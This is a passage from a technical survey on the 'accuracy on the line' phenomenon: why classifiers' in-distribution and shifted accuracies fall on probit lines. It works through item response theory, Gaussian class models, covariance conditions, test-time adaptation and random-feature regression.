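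Equating requires only a single shared ability and works with whatever curve results. Recht and colleagues also assume that difficulties are normally distributed, which makes the curve straight on probit axes. Cook and Eignor warn that no equating method works well for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. Many of the shifts that give clean lines change difficulty far more than a new edition of an exam would, so psychometrics gave no reason to expect the success of a one-skill description there.

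Researchers have since applied item response theory to AI systems. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) uses a discrimination parameter for each test example, which can reveal examples that better classifiers are less likely than worse ones to get right. The Gaussian difficulty model excludes such examples, but a shifted test set with enough of them would produce a line with a negative slope.

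Estimating skills and difficulties from a table of right and wrong answers usually requires the further assumption that answers are independent once skill is fixed. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out, this assumption fails if two questions depend on a shared factor other than skill. The derivation of the line does not need the assumption, because expected accuracy is the average of each example's probability of being answered correctly.

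### A floor for guessing

The Gaussian difficulty model gives a classifier of very low skill an accuracy near zero, although guessing would do better. Item response theory corrects this by adding a guessing parameter c, the chance level, which changes the accuracy to c + (1 − c) · Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). The points then fall on a line on probit axes only if each accuracy a is first replaced by (a − c)/(1 − c). Without this correction, they bend towards the point where both accuracies equal c.

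With c = 10% and the uniform rise in difficulty from the example above, the average probit slope is 0.98 between in-distribution accuracies of 60% and 95%, and 0.86 between 20% and 60%. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't prove that the shifted examples vary more in difficulty. Guessing might also explain part of the difference between the two published CIFAR-10.1 slopes, if the collection with the lower slope includes many weak networks.

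### Classifiers that differ in steepness

Two classifiers might respond differently to difficulty, one failing abruptly beyond a certain level and the other declining gradually. To allow for this, let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(a(s − τ)), where a larger a means a sharper decline. The event in step 1 becomes τ + Z/a < s, and since Z/a has variance 1/a²,

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1/a²))

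If a is the same for every classifier, this only changes the units of skill and difficulty. If a varies, classifiers with different values of a fall on different lines. For the uniform rise of 0.57 with σ = 1, the lines are parallel and have intercepts of −0.25 for a = 0.5, −0.40 for a = 1 and −0.51 for a = 2. Three classifiers with these values of a and 80% in-distribution accuracy would score 72.2%, 67.1% and 63.1% on the shifted data.

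Seven of the ImageNet networks that Recht and colleagues tested scored between 78.7% and 79.4% on the original images and between 67.1% and 67.9% on the new ones. In the worked example, a classifier only 15% steeper than another would score about one point lower on the shifted data, so if the model is right, these seven networks must have nearly equal steepness. This is less surprising than it would be for a broader collection, because most of them are convolutional networks of similar design.

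People's response curves also differ in slope. *Person Fit and Person Reliability* explains that the one-parameter model treats this variation as a form of misfit, while Lumsden (1977) showed that the slope can serve as an index of a person's reliability.

### Difficulty that is not normally distributed

Step 3 requires normally distributed difficulties. Under any other distribution, accuracy still increases with skill, so the classifiers lie on one rising curve, but that curve is generally not straight on probit axes.

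Suppose in-distribution difficulty is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the shifted examples have this same distribution, and the other half have a higher mean and the same standard deviation. The table gives shifted accuracy for two values of that higher mean, with the probit of each accuracy in brackets.

| In-distribution accuracy | Hard half has mean 3 | Hard half has mean 5 |
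|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.8% (−0.65) | 25.0% (−0.67) |
| 80% | 45.0% (−0.13) | 40.2% (−0.25) |
| 95% | 63.3% (0.34) | 49.0% (−0.03) |
| 99% | 78.6% (0.79) | 55.2% (0.13) |

With a mean of 3, the probit slope between neighbouring rows stays between 0.58 and 0.66, and a scatter plot would look almost straight. The random term Z blurs the two peaks together, so a good linear fit on probit axes is only weak evidence that difficulty is normally distributed. With a mean of 5, the slope falls from 0.51 to 0.23. Classifiers first learn to solve the easy half of the examples, then stall near 50% accuracy because hardly any of them can yet solve the hard half.

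A skewed distribution of difficulty also bends the line. If 5% of the shifted examples have wrong labels that no classifier reproduces, shifted accuracy can't exceed 95%, and the curve flattens as it approaches that level. The selection of images for ImageNet-A removed many easy ones, which may partly explain why its plot bends.

### More than one kind of skill

Neither unusual difficulties nor guessing can separate two classifiers with equal in-distribution accuracy, because equal accuracy still implies equal skill. A second skill can. Suppose that in-distribution success depends on s alone, while success on shifted data depends on s + t, where t is a classifier's ability to cope with the shift, such as tolerance of an unfamiliar tissue stain. The shifted probit becomes

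y = u · x + v + t / √(σ₂² + 1)

In the worked example with σ = 1, three classifiers with 80% in-distribution accuracy and t values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would score 53.5%, 67.1% and 78.7% on the shifted data. The term containing t is each classifier's effective robustness in probits.

Classifiers with two skills, s and t, can still fall on a line. If t rises in proportion to s across the classifiers tested, the line is steeper, and if t falls faster than s rises, it slopes downwards. Points scatter around the line only when classifiers with the same s differ in t. If σ = 1, t would have to vary by about 2.3 units to produce the spread that Miller and colleagues found on Camelyon17 among classifiers with 95% in-distribution accuracy. That is as large as the difference in s between a classifier with 50% in-distribution accuracy and one with 95%.

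Multidimensional item response theory covers such cases by replacing the curve that links ability to success with a surface over two or more abilities (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025).

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one skill is enough to describe the progress of language models. It used data from the evaluation organisation METR, which include estimates of how long each task takes a human expert. Recent gains seemed to be moving towards harder tasks, but a Rasch model with a single rising ability reproduced most of this pattern, because newer language models already had little room to improve on easy tasks.

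They then looked for a remainder in the results of 66 models on 1,055 competitive-programming problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems and used it to predict success on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 did about 0.40 logits better than predicted, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. If we treat the easy and medium problems as the in-distribution test and the hard ones as the shifted test, the newer models lie above the older models' line.

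This could be a second skill or a difference in how sharply success depends on ability. When Meng and colleagues estimated both effects together, the answer was unstable and changed sign depending on where the calculation started. They obtained the 0.40 by assuming that success depends on ability no more sharply on hard problems than on easier ones, which they consider the conservative choice. The result also comes from a single benchmark.

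Adding a second skill can describe the Camelyon17 results once the scores are known, but these models can't be used to predict that a new hospital will require a second skill and synthetic fog will not. Difficulty and skill summarize which examples classifiers get right, and the models include no images, training data or learning procedure from which to derive them.

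## Do classifiers agree on which examples are hard?

In the difficulty models, the ranking of examples from easy to hard is the same for every classifier. A scatter plot of accuracies can't confirm this, because two classifiers with equal accuracy may correctly classify quite different images. Better tests vary the test images and compare how the classifiers respond, or examine the right and wrong answers on each example.

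### Images that annotators selected less often

Recht and colleagues came closest to varying difficulty experimentally. They built three ImageNet test sets, and accuracy on each followed its own line when plotted against in-distribution accuracy. All the candidate images came from Flickr, and the team removed mislabelled ones by hand. The sets differed only in how the team used the crowdworkers' selection frequencies.

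| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy differs by almost 14 points between the hardest and easiest sets, about as much as it varies across all the convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and networks built to match it. The crowdworkers judged the images, not the classifiers' answers, so the experiment supports the idea that images have a difficulty that doesn't depend on any one classifier and affects them all.

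Selection frequency can't be the difficulty scale itself, though. The original images had an average frequency of 0.71, lower than any of the new sets, yet classifiers did better on them than on two of the three. Much of this mismatch comes from noise that Engstrom and colleagues later corrected for. The experiment also compares only average accuracies, which would fall for every classifier even if each one failed on different images in the harder set. Recht and colleagues couldn't say what makes the less frequently selected images harder, but they suggest object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possibilities.

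### Images that all networks get right or wrong

A more direct check is to count the images that all classifiers get right or all get wrong. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared 13 variants of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, that differed in details such as the optimiser, random starting weights, training data order or architecture. The variants averaged 69% accuracy on the original ImageNet images. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If the images had been equally hard and the variants' errors independent, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% of the images and all 13 wrong on almost none.

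The Gaussian difficulty model can reproduce these shares if difficulty varies widely. Suppose 13 equally skilled classifiers each score 69% and answer independently once an image's difficulty is fixed. With σ = 3, the model predicts that all 13 are right on 49% of the images and all are wrong on 14%. It also predicts that pairs of networks agree on which images they miss at a level of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Meding and colleagues measured about 0.7. Adjusting σ alone is thus enough to match three measurements. But these networks were closely related, and the calculation counts any weakness they share as difficulty.

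A second collection of 11 networks was much more varied. It included a vision transformer, a network that uses only small patches of each image, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. For 46.0% of the images, at least 10 of the 11 networks were right, and for 11.5%, at least 10 were wrong. Wrong labels account for only a small share of the images that every network missed. When volunteers saw one of these images and one that nearly all the networks got right, they picked the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time.

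The networks agreed much less about the images that only some of them classified correctly, and these images decide which network scores higher. When Meding and colleagues removed the images that all the networks got right or all got wrong, agreement between many pairs fell almost to chance. Some of this fall is arithmetic, because dropping those images removes agreements but no disagreements. For the 13 ResNet-18 variants, an agreement of 0.7 on all images implies about 0.3 on the remainder. Values near zero, the chance level, are well below that, which suggests that a common difficulty scale separates easy images from hard ones but ranks those in the middle poorly.

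### How success on one image changes as networks improve

A single scale also implies that a more skilled classifier is at least as likely as a less skilled one to get any given image right. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, proved that this follows from Recht and colleagues' model. To test it, they trained each type of network 50 times on random parts of the CIFAR-10 training set and evaluated the networks repeatedly during training. For each test image, they plotted an "accuracy profile", which shows the share of networks that classified the image correctly against the networks' overall accuracy at that stage of training.

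Some profiles are flat, either because weak networks already classify the image correctly or because strong ones still fail. Others rise along with overall accuracy. But a significant fraction of images in standard datasets have profiles that fall in places, by a total of more than 10 percentage points. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football. Only the more accurate networks detect the ball, which makes them less likely to answer "Dalmatian". Ambiguous labels like this one explain some, but not all, of the falling profiles.

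Kaplun and colleagues went on to build a whole test set from such images, called CIFAR-10-Neg.

1. They started from CINIC-10 and kept only the images that a CLIP model adapted to CIFAR-10 classified correctly, to exclude wrong or ambiguous labels.
2. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each remaining image's profile fell.
3. They took the 100 images with the largest falls in each of the ten classes.

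As a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on these 1,000 CINIC-10 images drops by about 20 points. The same happens with DenseNet-121, a different architecture that was not used to select the images. Yet Miller and colleagues found one of their closest linear fits on CINIC-10 as a whole, so averaging over many images can completely hide these reversals.

Salaudeen and colleagues found similar subsets in other shifted datasets. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the team took care to separate images that the best models get wrong from images that are simply hard to classify. Both groups chose their images after seeing how models performed on them, so their results prove that such images exist, but not that an ordinary shift would contain many of them.

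Falling profiles contradict a common difficulty scale, but they don't by themselves rule out the linear trend. At each level of in-distribution accuracy, a network's expected shifted accuracy is the average of the shifted images' profiles. If all networks share the same profiles, their points lie on one curve, which rises as long as the rising profiles outweigh the falling ones. Shared profiles are a weaker requirement than a shared difficulty ranking, because each image's profile may change differently as in-distribution accuracy increases.

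The evidence for shared profiles is mixed. Kaplun and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10.2 images at equal overall accuracy. The two networks' success rates on single images differed noticeably, but by much less than if the rates were unrelated. Pretraining made a larger difference than architecture. On the CIFAR-10 test images, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch had profiles closer to those of a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch than to those of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining also removed almost all the falling profiles, and pretrained networks that did better on CIFAR-10 also did better on CIFAR-10-Neg. Different architectures trained on the same data may therefore share one set of profiles, but not with networks pretrained on other data.

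### One skill or several in language models

Language models have given researchers much larger tables of right and wrong answers for fitting item response models. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest that one dominant ability can be expected because all these models learn mainly by predicting internet text.

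If models differ in only one ability, those that answer a particular question correctly should tend to have higher total scores. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions that violate this pattern in nine benchmarks and gave the 50 most suspicious in each to expert reviewers. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of the 50 were faulty. For one arithmetic question, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Some apparent evidence against a single ability therefore comes from faulty questions, but Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a real second ability can produce the same statistical signs.

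Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested whether science and mathematics questions measure a different ability from the other subjects. They fitted a statistical model to 1,000 language models' answers on MMLU's 14,042 questions, giving each language model one ability for science and mathematics and another for everything else. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. Separating them raised the total log-likelihood of held-out answers by 243.6 nats, which is a statistically clear gain but amounts to only 0.0003 nats per answer over about 700,000 answers.

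A search for any pattern finds more than a test for one fixed in advance. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, placed models and questions on a two-dimensional map, where a model does better on nearby questions than its general ability suggests. For 100 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the map reduced the average prediction loss per held-out answer from 0.354 to 0.332 nats, compared with a baseline that already adjusted each model separately for every combination of task and correct answer.

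The map partly reflects models' preferences for particular answers. In a task about who is telling the truth, one model was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Another did the reverse. Their accuracies were 49% and 51%, so they would be close together on the horizontal axis of a scatter plot. If a shifted test had 80% "Yes" answers and the two models kept to this pattern, the first would score 80% and the second 20%.

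Factor analyses of whole-benchmark scores give stronger evidence for a single ability. One factor explains 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 79.4% among frontier models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component explains 90% of the variance and the second 7% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis whose second component separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead selects four factors.

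These percentages overstate how well one scale describes individual questions, because a benchmark score is an average in which many differences between models cancel out. The percentages also rise when the collection includes both very weak and very strong models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis, the method behind the 79.4% and 90% figures, treats measurement error in each benchmark as shared variance.

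### The error left in predicted accuracy

Classifiers disagree a lot about individual images, but a single scale still predicts their shifted accuracy well. On ImageNetV2, the probit line came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of each of the five models checked earlier. An accuracy near 70% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point, so a second skill could explain little of the remaining error.

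Two classifiers can disagree often and still have similar accuracy, because their disagreements cancel out. Two networks with 69% accuracy and an agreement of 0.7 differ on about 13% of images, or 1,300 out of 10,000. If a coin toss decided which network was right on each of those, their numbers of correct answers would typically differ by only 36, or 0.4 percentage points. In an extreme case from Luo and colleagues, exactly one of two language models was right on 2,158 of 5,761 questions, yet their totals differed by 14.

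Cancellation fails when the shift favours examples that particular classifiers are good at, as in the "Yes" and "No" example. On CIFAR-10-Neg, a single difficulty scale predicts the wrong direction for networks trained from scratch. On Camelyon17, it would have to predict the same shifted accuracy for classifiers whose actual shifted accuracies differ widely.

MMLU gives a rough idea of the error for language models if we treat its non-science questions as the in-distribution test and its science questions as the shifted one, though the item response fits don't measure a shift directly. The correlation of 0.965 between the two abilities leaves about 7% of the variance in science ability unpredicted. If the models' science scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and rose in proportion to ability, the typical error would be about 2.6 points. This is larger than the error on ImageNetV2,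 but still small enough for a scatter plot to look like a line.

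## Gaussian classes and linear classifiers

The difficulty models start from the classifiers' answers and leave out the inputs. Miller and colleagues instead specified a distribution of inputs, a way of shifting it and a family of classifiers, and derived both accuracies from these. The set-up is much simpler than any image dataset, but with it one can prove that a linear relationship appears and identify which changes to the shift remove it.

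### Two clouds and a random shift

An input x is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, which means that they vary equally in every direction, with variance σ². One cloud has its centre at the vector μ and the other at −μ. The shift changes both the centres and the width:

- μ becomes αμ + βΔ
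- σ becomes γσ

α, β and γ are positive constants, and Δ is a unit vector in a random direction. An α below 1 moves the clouds closer together, a γ above 1 widens them, and βΔ shifts the two centres in opposite directions.

A linear classifier has a weight vector θ, with one weight per coordinate of the input x, and predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx. Its accuracy can be derived in three steps.

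1. The classifier is right when y · θᵀx is positive.
2. On in-distribution data, y · θᵀx has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.
3. The probability that such a variable is positive is Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)), which is the in-distribution accuracy.

Putting the shifted centre and width into the same formula gives

shifted accuracy = Φ((α · θᵀμ + β · θᵀΔ) / (γσ‖θ‖))

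and taking probits of both accuracies gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

Without its last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. The last term is the classifier's distance from the line.

### Why the random direction hardly matters

The quantity θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is the component of Δ along θ. Because Δ is equally likely to point in any direction, its component along any fixed θ has the same distribution as its first coordinate. The squares of Δ's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. When d is large, Δ is therefore almost perpendicular to any θ fixed in advance.

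A standard inequality makes this precise: the component exceeds z in size with probability at most 2e^(−dz²/2). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for z gives the theorem of Miller and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's distance from the line, in probits, is at most

(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

For δ = 5%, the bound is:

| Dimension d | If β/(γσ) = 1 | If β/(γσ) = 15.8, as in the simulation below |
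|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.14 |

A bound of 4.3 probits is uninformative because it is wider than the whole range of most scatter plots. A bound of 0.14 places a classifier predicted to score 81.5% between about 78% and 85%. Making the bound hold for N classifiers at once replaces 2/δ with 2N/δ, which raises it only from 0.14 to 0.20 for a hundred classifiers.

The theorem requires only that θ be independent of Δ. Any procedure that computes θ from in-distribution data alone satisfies this, whatever its loss function, regularisation or number of training examples. The model therefore reproduces two of the observed facts, that classifiers trained in different ways fall on the same line and that more in-distribution data moves a classifier along it.

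### A line through chance

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the line has slope 0.7 on probit axes.

| In-distribution accuracy | Its probit | Times 0.7 | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 57% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 95% |

The predicted intercept is always zero, so the line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%. This is because a classifier whose θ is perpendicular to μ performs at chance, and rescaling the clouds doesn't change that. The prediction is sharper than the difficulty model's, which allows any intercept. At first sight it is wrong, because the published intercepts for the six shifts with clear lines range from −0.16 to −0.31.

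The theorem covers two classes, though, and all six of those tasks have more. For a rough ten-class version, suppose a classifier computes ten scores with independent normal noise of variance 1, and the right class's score is on average m higher than the others. The classifier is right when that score exceeds the highest of the other nine. The highest of nine standard normal variables is roughly normal, with mean 1.49 and standard deviation 0.60, so the probit of the accuracy is roughly (m − 1.49)/1.17. A shift that multiplies m by u then gives a line with slope u and intercept −1.27 · (1 − u), which passes through the point where both accuracies are at the ten-class chance level of 10%.

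This fits the four CIFAR-10 lines from Baek and colleagues, which pass almost exactly through chance, but not the line through Recht and colleagues' strong CIFAR-10 models, which misses it. On ImageNetV2, a line through chance would have an intercept of about −0.17 instead of −0.31. Shrinking the gap between classes relative to the noise can't explain intercepts this low when the slopes are so close to 1.

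### The simulation

Miller and colleagues checked the theorem with d = 100,000, a random μ of length 1, σ ≈ 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. They trained logistic and ridge regressions, two standard linear methods, on 30 to 100 examples. To spread out the accuracies, they varied the regularisation and restricted the classifiers to the first 50 to 3,000 coordinates. The linear classifiers fell close to the predicted line.

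The displacement βΔ is nearly as long as αμ in this simulation, but it has little effect. For a classifier θ to reach 90% accuracy, the component of μ along θ only has to be 0.04, because the noise in any one direction is so small. The component of Δ along θ is typically 0.003. After multiplying by α/σ and β/σ, the μ and Δ components contribute about 0.90 and 0.05 to the shifted probit.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also followed the line, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they aren't linear. Miller and colleagues suggest that a similar analysis might apply if these classifiers' decision boundaries are nearly linear in this setting, but they don't prove it. This leaves a large gap between the theorem and the observations, since most classifiers in real scatter plots are nonlinear.

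The simulation's setting also yields a line without a common scale of difficulty. Suppose two linear classifiers with 90% accuracy were trained on separate examples using all the coordinates. Their weight vectors are almost perpendicular, so their errors are almost independent, and they are both wrong on the same input only about 1% of the time. Meding and colleagues found that real networks miss the same images far more often. The Gaussian class model can therefore predict accuracies correctly even when it is badly wrong about which inputs the classifiers miss.

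### How much depends on the Gaussian assumption

The proof uses the normal distribution only for the weighted sum θᵀx. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is nearly normal even if the terms are not. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) uses this to prove a theorem in which the noise must be independent across coordinates and have the same variance in each, but need not be normal. A trained classifier is the ideal weight vector for its training distribution plus a random error, which depends on the algorithm and shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

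As the dimension and the number of examples grow together, the classifiers approach a probit line through chance, with slope

(cos₂ · ρ₂) / (cos₁ · ρ₁)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the in-distribution and shifted test data. Each cosine measures the angle between the class centre in the training data and the one in the test data, and ρ is the distance of the test centre from the origin divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the in-distribution test data match the training data and the shift turns the centre by 30 degrees without changing ρ, the slope is 0.87. The number of training examples and the effect of the algorithm cancel out. This version no longer needs a random shift direction, because the classifiers' own errors supply the randomness.

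Some evidence suggests that the Gaussian assumption is reasonable for the features that modern networks compute. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) tested lower-dimensional projections of CLIP's features for normality, class by class. The average p-values were often above 0.05, so the tests often failed to reject normality. This doesn't show that the features are normal, but only their projections matter for a linear classifier.

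### Shifts aimed at a classifier

The argument from randomness fails if an adversary who knows θ chooses Δ. The adversary can set Δ = c · θ/‖θ‖, which has component c along θ in any dimension and moves the shifted probit by βc/(γσ).

In their simulation of this case, Miller and colleagues picked one linear classifier and set c = −0.03. With the parameters above, that lowers its shifted probit by 0.47, so a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy would score about 66% on the shifted data instead of 82%. This Δ is only 3% as long as the random one, but it has about nine times the random one's typical effect. The targeted classifier fell furthest from the line, and the classifiers as a group no longer followed a linear trend.

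Adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause errors, behave the same way. Miller and colleagues noted in 2021 that CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist a common attack reached about 65% accuracy under it and 91% on clean images, while ordinary networks scored between 0 and 10% under attack. No single rising line could fit both groups. ImageNet-A, whose plot is bent, may be a milder case, since its makers designed it to cause errors in one particular network.

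Pretraining on data that carry information about Δ also breaks the independence, but it tends to lift classifiers above the line.

### Shifts that change the shape of the clouds

Real data don't vary equally in every direction. Let Σ be the covariance of each class, the matrix that records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The variance of θᵀx within a class is then θᵀΣθ, and the in-distribution accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ)). Now suppose that the shift does nothing except add round noise with variance σ′² to the inputs. The variance of the weighted sum becomes

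θᵀΣθ + σ′²‖θ‖²

so the shifted probit is the in-distribution probit divided by

√(1 + σ′²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ)

If the original classes have the same variance in every direction, ‖θ‖²/θᵀΣθ is the same for every θ, and all classifiers stay on one line. Otherwise, the drop in accuracy depends on the classifier, and those that rely on low-variance directions lose the most because the new noise is large compared with the original variance there.

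Miller and colleagues simulated this with 500 coordinates, of which 490 had a variance of 1/2 and ten had a variance of 1/200. Their list of parameters gives the added noise a variance of 1/8. If every coordinate contributes equally to the length of μ, the formulas give:

| Classifier with the best in-distribution accuracy using | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| the 490 noisy coordinates | 91.9% | 89.5% |
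| the 10 quiet coordinates | 97.7% | 65.3% |
| all 500 coordinates | 99.3% | 71.8% |

The classifier using only the noisy coordinates is the least accurate in-distribution and the most accurate after the shift. In the simulation, the linear trend disappeared, and the classifiers with high shifted accuracy had a stronger penalty on ‖θ‖². This penalty discourages the large weights needed to exploit the quiet coordinates. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values didn't produce high shifted accuracy.

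A line holds for every possible θ only if the shift changes the variance of θᵀx by the same factor in all directions, which means the shifted covariance must be a multiple of Σ. Σ itself can be any covariance matrix. If the shift also scales the class means by α without changing their direction, the line again has slope α/γ and passes through the point where both accuracies are at chance.

This condition is stricter than necessary for classifiers that differ in only a few ways. In *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) approximate classifiers trained by gradient descent as mixtures of a random vector and the best possible classifier. In high dimensions, the mixing proportion alone nearly determines both accuracies, so these classifiers lie close to a single curve even when the covariance changes shape. With the covariances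 from the simulation, mixtures with in-distribution accuracies of 72%, 86% and 99% would score about 65%, 69% and 72% on the shifted data, so the curve flattens as accuracy rises. The points would scatter only if the classifiers divided their weights differently between less noisy and noisier directions.

### Noise matched to the images

The covariance condition may explain why Gaussian noise breaks the trend on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so images vary much more in large, smooth patterns than in fine detail. Independent noise in every pixel adds the same variance to both, which changes the shape of the covariance.

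To test this, Miller and colleagues made a second noisy version of the CIFAR-10 test images. The new noise was similar in magnitude to the first, but its covariance matched that of the images, so adding it rescaled the pixel covariance without changing its shape. The linear fit across the same models had an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.44 for the isotropic noise.

This experiment is the best evidence for the Gaussian class model in Miller and colleagues' paper, because they derived the prediction from the model and then built a new shift to test it. But the theorem concerns linear classifiers and the covariance within each class, while the experiment used mostly deep networks and the covariance of the whole dataset. Fog gave an even better fit than the matched noise, and the model doesn't explain why fog should act like a rescaling. For many corruptions, the linear fit is also better on ImageNet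 than on CIFAR-10, which they leave as an open question. They acknowledge that their model can't yet predict which real shifts will produce a line.

### Testing the condition inside networks

A deep network's last layer is a linear classifier on the features that earlier layers compute, so the theorem might apply to those features even if it doesn't apply to pixels. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examines this for CIFAR-10 with round Gaussian noise. For each class, it compares the features' mean and covariance on clean and noisy images by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors or matrices differ only in scale.

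They also adapted networks to the noisy images without using labels. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise internal signals using averages stored during training. The simplest method, BN_Adapt, replaces these averages with ones computed from the test images.

| Networks | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances | R² of the accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, not adapted | 0.691 | 0.750 | 0.18 |
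| No normalisation layers | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.29 |
| Layer normalisation, which stores no averages | 0.935 | 0.854 | 0.56 |
| Batch normalisation, adapted with BN_Adapt | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.99 |

The line becomes clearer as the features come closer to meeting the condition. On ImageNet images with shot noise, another kind of pixel noise, adapted networks followed a line even though they still lost about 40 points of accuracy, so the clearer line isn't merely a result of adaptation closing the gap between the two accuracies.

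Kim and colleagues also predicted the slope, which the difficulty models can't do from first principles. They estimated α and γ from the average change in size of the features' means and covariances. For adapted networks of different architectures, the predicted slope α/γ was 0.751 and the measured slope was 0.758. The match was looser across networks saved at different stages of training, with a predicted slope of 0.782 and a measured slope of 0.838. Computing the class means requires labelled shifted data, so this method is useful for testing the theory but not for forecasting accuracy on a new shift.

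The theorem assumes that all classifiers work on the same inputs, but each network computes its own features and so has its own α/γ. Across architectures, this ratio had a standard deviation of 0.075. At 90% in-distribution accuracy, a difference of that size would change a network's accuracy on shifted data by about 2.4 points. The Gaussian class model doesn't explain why networks with different designs have such similar ratios.

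Cosine similarity is also a lenient test of the covariance condition, since the directions with the most variance dominate it. In the 500-coordinate simulation, where the trend disappeared, the original and shifted covariances have a cosine similarity above 0.99, because the ten low-variance coordinates that broke the trend barely affect it. A value of 0.972 therefore can't establish that the condition holds in the directions the networks use.

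*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) finds that the choice of covariance also matters for linear classifiers trained on a network's internal signals. A measure of how well these classifiers rank shifted examples was almost linear in a covariance-weighted similarity between classifiers, with an R² of 0.98. When the similarity was weighted by the wrong covariance matrix, the relationship became S-shaped and the R² fell to 0.83.

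Aligning the features may not be the only way to restore a linear trend. When Kim and colleagues adapted only the final classifier, leaving the features unchanged, R² was 0.80, well above that of any unadapted group. On Camelyon17, TENT, which also adjusts the normalisation layers to make the network's predictions more confident, raised R² from below 0.4 to 0.97 and cut the average error on the new hospital's slides from 34% to 14%. However, the alignment figures come from noisy CIFAR-10 images, so it remains uncertain whether the new hospital's stain disrupted the Camelyon17 trend by changing the shape of the features' covariance.

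## Random-feature regression under a change of input covariance

In the Gaussian class model, a shift that changes the shape of the covariance can scatter the classifiers off the line. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) analyses random-feature regression, where the points stay on an exact line for any new covariance, provided that the trained models differ only in their number of features. The result concerns squared error (the average squared difference between a predicted number and the true one) instead of accuracy, so lower values are better on both axes.

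The shift is a covariate shift, meaning the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its label is a fixed weighted sum of these numbers, and the n training labels also contain random noise of variance σ². Training and test inputs differ only in their covariance.

### Ordinary linear regression

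The simplest case is ordinary least squares, which estimates the d weights directly. We choose directions along which the training inputs vary independently. Along each direction, the training inputs have variance λ and the test inputs have variance r.

1. The expected squared error of the estimated weight in a direction is proportional to 1/λ, because inputs that hardly vary in a direction carry little information about its weight.
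2. A wrong weight does more damage if the test inputs vary a lot in its direction, so its contribution to the test error is proportional to r.
3. Adding up the contributions gives, for n > d + 1,

shifted error = σ² · d/(n − d − 1) · (average of r/λ over the d directions)

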